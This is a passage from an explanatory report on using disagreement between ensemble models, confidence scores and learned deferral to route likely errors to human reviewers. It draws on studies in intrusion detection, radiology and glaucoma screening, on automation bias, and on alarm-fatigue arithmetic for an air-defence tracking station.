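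The simulated ensembles had 3 to 50 members. Each member's score contained an error that all members shared and a random error of its own. In most settings, these random errors were larger for a "shifted" group of cases, which represented unfamiliar ones. When 10% of cases could be reviewed, ranking by disagreement caught fewer errors in all 40 settings than ranking by the entropy of the averaged prediction. The gap ranged from 13 to 65 percentage points.

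The main reason is that ranking by disagreement alone ignores each module's own uncertainty, which this entropy includes. Suppose three modules give one track threat probabilities of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, and another track 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. If the averages are accurate, the label "threat" has a 48% chance of being wrong for the first track and 9% for the second. Entropy ranks the first track higher (1.00 bits against 0.43), but disagreement ranks the second higher (0.06 bits against 0.001), so officers using disagreement would spend their time on the label less likely to be wrong.

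Adding members made this worse. In the settings with the noisiest shifted cases, the loss from using disagreement grew from 13 points with three members to 57 with 50. A larger ensemble averages away its members' separate errors, so shifted cases become hardly more error-prone than ordinary ones, and most of the remaining errors come from the component of error that all members share. Bernardino and Aparicio prove, for a slightly different way of averaging, that the extra information that the members' scatter gives about errors shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of members. Yet the scatter separates shifted cases from ordinary ones more clearly as members are added, so an ensemble can become better at detecting unfamiliar cases while becoming worse at flagging errors.

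Bernardino and Aparicio did not test a trained detector or human reviewers. Their simulation also favors entropy, because its members are never confidently wrong in the systematic way that real models can be. Among small language models, a second model's surprise ranked errors better than the first model's own entropy. A station would have to compare both rankings on its own labelled tracks.

### When disagreement is routine

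Some cases produce disagreement all the time. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) describes a legitimate server that many infected devices connect to. Intrusion-detection software labels the devices malicious and the server harmless. The server's label is correct even though it differs from its neighbours' labels, and the same pattern is familiar from other shared servers.

Their method compares a device with its neighbours in a network, but the same idea applies to comparing modules. Suppose the station's physics model and rule set disagree on 90% of gliders, which fly slowly and seldom file flight plans. Officers learn almost nothing from another disagreement over a glider. If the same modules disagree on only one airliner in 1,000, a disagreement over an airliner is worth checking. An alarm should therefore be based on whether the disagreement is unusual for that kind of case.

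PairAudit learns which patterns are common for devices with similar features and looks for devices that don't fit. It starts with a queue of the software's least certain predictions and proposes to replace up to a third of them. Reviewers first check a random sample of pairs, each with one proposed addition and one case it would replace. The rest of the swap goes ahead only if the results indicate at least a 95% chance that it would find more errors.

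Tao and Jiang tested this on four collections of network traffic, leaving one type of attack out of the training data each time. With a 10% review budget, corrected errors rose from 225 to 328 in one collection and from 1,098 to 1,887 in another. The paired checks used about 5% to 7% of the budget. In all four collections, the method found more errors on the unfamiliar attack and somewhat fewer on familiar traffic. In a separate test with a bad proposed swap, the paired checks prevented the swap every time. The checks reduced the number of corrections by 23 out of 1,120, while adopting the swap unchecked would have reduced it by 257.

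Adjusting for the kind of device worked better than treating all devices alike in all four collections, which is the most direct support for the idea. However, a simpler score based on distance from known examples corrected more errors in two of the collections. Tao and Jiang also chose the collections retrospectively and assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

### Medical images

Base rates also determine the usefulness of the brain-scan monitor built by Fang and colleagues. Its five models are networks of different designs, trained on 18,370 public scans. The monitor sorts the commercial program's results into groups with increased, similar or decreased confidence, based on how many of the five models agree with the program. In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey describes a display that shows doctors this confidence level as green, yellow or red.

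The table shows the estimated effect of having a radiologist review the decreased-confidence group. Gains are relative to the program's accuracy on results of that type, and false alarms are reviews of correct results.

| Patients with a bleed | Gain, "bleeding" results | False alarms | Gain, "no bleeding" results | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
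| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When few patients have a bleed, many of the program's "bleeding" results are wrong, so the alarm can catch many errors among them. The program's "no bleeding" results are then right 98% of the time, so flags on those are mostly false alarms. These gains assume that the radiologist corrects every error in the group, as *Arguing Machines* did.

The green group needs as much thought as the red one. All five models agreed with the program on 1,617 scans, and the program was wrong on 138 of those (8.5%, compared with 35% of the rest). The published counts imply that 117 of those errors were bleeds that the program and all five models missed. A doctor who looks less carefully at green results would give these patients the least attention, and Fang and colleagues warn of such false confidence.

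A green label may also be less reliable for some patients than for others. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same monitor, reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race.

An alarm based on one module's own confidence can require much less human review. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, treating results with a confidence below 60% as suspicious would have sent 73 more scans (2.46% of the total) to a radiologist and reduced missed bleeds from 19 to 16. That is about 24 extra reviews for each additional bleed found.

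### Kidney tumours and an unfamiliar set of scans

Disagreement can also show whether a program has outlined a tumour badly. In *AI in the Loop*, Gottlich, Korfiatis and colleagues (2023) used five models, each trained on a different four fifths of the same scans. They measured the similarity of two outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. If outlines of 100 and 120 cubic millimetres share 99, the score is 198/220, or 0.90.

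Five models form ten pairs, so each scan has ten Dice scores. The system flagged a CT scan if the median score was below 0.90, a figure based on how closely human experts agree with one another. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold without labelled errors, because it flags a scan only when the models differ more than experts normally do.

The alarm flagged eight of 50 familiar CT scans. The combined outline matched the human one with an average Dice score of 0.52 on those eight and 0.91 on the rest. Gottlich and colleagues then tested the alarm on 300 scans from a public collection. These scans generally showed smaller tumours and used only one of the several types of contrast imaging in the training data. The alarm flagged 122 of them, and the average score was 0.37 on those and 0.89 on the rest. The flagged scans tended to show small tumours.

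The way of summarising the ten scores changed the workload a great deal:

| Alarm sounds on the public scans if | Scans flagged | Average score of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Even the most similar pair is below 0.90 | 74 (25%) | 0.85 |
| The median pair is below 0.90 | 122 (41%) | 0.89 |
| The least similar pair is below 0.90 | 162 (54%) | 0.91 |

The share of flagged scans rose from 16% to 41% when the scans changed. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs should do this, but it more than doubles the review work just when the situation is new. If the station's alarms rose in the same proportion, from 50 to about 127 a day, and its officers could check 60 a day, about 470 tracks would be left unchecked after a week.

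### Training a model to ask for help

Designers can also train a model to decide when to pass a case to a person, an approach called learned deferral. "Defer" becomes an extra answer the model can give, and the training penalises both wrong answers and unnecessary deferrals. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two such methods with five that defer when a measure of uncertainty is high. They used about 101,000 eye photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma.

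On familiar images, both learned methods at first deferred the right cases, but one did worse once it deferred more than about 15% of all images, and the other once it deferred more than about 40%. One of the two had mostly learned to defer images of glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Three of the uncertainty methods improved steadily as they deferred more. On images with added noise, measuring disagreement among ten separately trained networks did not work as intended. Only two methods still did, and both measured the variation among ten versions of a network drawn from a single training run.

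Wundram and Baumgartner also tested the models on photographs from a camera new to them. Every model classified these badly, and the ensemble recognised only 4% of the glaucoma cases, so they didn't test deferral on these images. That test would have been especially useful, because a good alarm should have sent nearly all of the images to a doctor.

### Does seeing the disagreement help people decide?

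Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking hard enough for signs that it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see the separate outputs of a system's parts. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model. Everyone saw the model's overall assessment, and half also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and the other on the technical details.

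The overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. The researchers had expected visible disagreement to help people reject wrong advice, but it made no difference. Visible agreement made people more trusting:

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
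| Verdicts disagree: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Showing agreement raised accuracy by 3.8 points, but only because the advice was usually correct. If the advice had been correct half the time and people had responded the same way, their accuracy would have fallen from 54% to 53%. People also rejected correct advice more than twice as often as incorrect advice. In every condition, they did worse than the model would have done alone.

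The experiment leaves open whether people can learn to use disagreement. Nobody told the participants what disagreement meant or whether their answers were correct, and it didn't help predict errors in this test. The test also included only 16 wrong verdicts, eight on cars where the separate verdicts agreed and eight on cars where they disagreed.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found a stronger response to dissent. Their 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants answered before and after reading advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each of which was right 70% of the time. Three advisers led to better final answers than one on two of the three tasks, and five gave no further benefit.

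The table shows what people with three advisers did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched when the majority was right: unanimous / split | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

When a single adviser dissented, people were much more likely to keep a correct answer, but also less likely to drop a wrong one. With five advisers, people's answers improved after a four-to-one split but not measurably after a three-to-two split. This matters for an alarm because it is most likely to send near-even splits to a person.

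Both experiments found that unanimous advice is persuasive even when it is wrong. They found different effects of dissent, which may be partly due to their designs. Mishra and colleagues compared people who could and couldn't see the separate verdicts on the same cars, while Tsuchiya and Baba compared unanimous cases with different, split cases. People might have resisted the advice on the split cases anyway. Mishra and colleagues saw a hint of this, since people rejected wrong advice somewhat more often on cars where the model's verdicts were split, even when they couldn't see the split.

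### Vigilance and alarm fatigue

A backup can make people less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear facilities, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can reduce security, because each guard may be less watchful if he believes others will notice a threat, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Sagan also warned that a single cause can make several safeguards fail.

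Relying on an alarm can cancel its benefit. Suppose an officer working alone spots 90% of threats, and the station adds an alarm that flags 80% of them. If the officer and the alarm miss threats independently, together they catch 98%. If the officer relaxes and spots only 50%, together they catch 90%, the same as the officer did alone. If the officer stops looking at unflagged tracks and still spots 90% of the flagged threats, the station catches only 72%.

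Repeated false alarms can have a similar effect by causing alarm fatigue, a loss of attention. When only 1.2% of flagged tracks are novel, an officer who dismisses every alarm is right 98.8% of the time. Even if officers check carefully, recognising 70% of the novel tracks they receive and mistaking only 1% of the ordinary ones for novel, they will report 42 real cases and 50 false ones.

There is less evidence on how fast attention fades than on agreement. Fang and colleagues warn in their policy brief that unnecessary alerts can undermine trust, but their study didn't test doctors' reactions. The car buyers judged only 16 listings and the participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment judged 50 cases, so neither experiment could show how months of false alarms affect a reviewer.

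### Designing the review

Reviewers need the evidence behind a case as well as the votes. An officer should see the balloon's speed, height and radar echo, along with each module's verdict, since the minority may be right. The crew of Air France 447 had a list of what had switched off but no clear statement of the cause. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and telling people how often such conflicts have meant an error. Asking officers for their own judgement first may help, but it isn't enough, because Tsuchiya and Baba's participants answered first and still often abandoned correct answers when a unanimous panel disagreed with them.

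The review form should also let officers reject every module's answer. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) argues against any fixed rule for cases where a doctor and an AI system differ, such as always deferring to the system or always asking a second doctor. Both may be wrong, or each may be partly right. In the paper's invented example, a program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who has a history of bleeding and fears the drug. The doctor has information from talking with the patient that the program lacks. An officer may likewise know about a military exercise that isn't in any module's data.

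The threshold also has to keep flags to a number the officers have time to check. If they need five minutes per track and have four hours a day, they can check 48 tracks. The station needs a plan for a sudden rise in flags, such as calling in more staff or checking the tracks nearest to protected sites first.

The system must do something while a case waits for review, and the safest choice depends on the task. A hospital can withhold a result. *State of the AI* describes image-analysis programs whose output enters the image archive only if a radiologist accepts it. The radiologist can also reject it or send it back for correction. Railway signals can stop both trains, but an aircraft in flight can't wait. An air-defence station can keep tracking an object without firing, but waiting is dangerous if the object is an armed drone, so the station needs a deadline after which a senior officer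 decides.

Someone also has to check cases on which the modules agree, since errors there raise no alarm. Random checks work well if these errors are fairly common. If 1% of the agreed cases are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Rare novel cases are much harder to find this way. In the opening example, the alarm leaves 94,945 tracks unflagged, and 40 of those are novel. A random sample of 500 has only a 19% chance of including a novel track, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 7,100 checks. The station could do better by using part of its audit on tracks that a separate novelty detector ranks as unusual.

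Like the car buyers, an auditor who knows that all the modules agreed may be less likely to notice that the modules were wrong. The station could mix tracks the modules agreed on into the ordinary review queue and hide the modules' scores until the officer decides. It could also add a few recorded threats with known answers to measure how many the officers miss.
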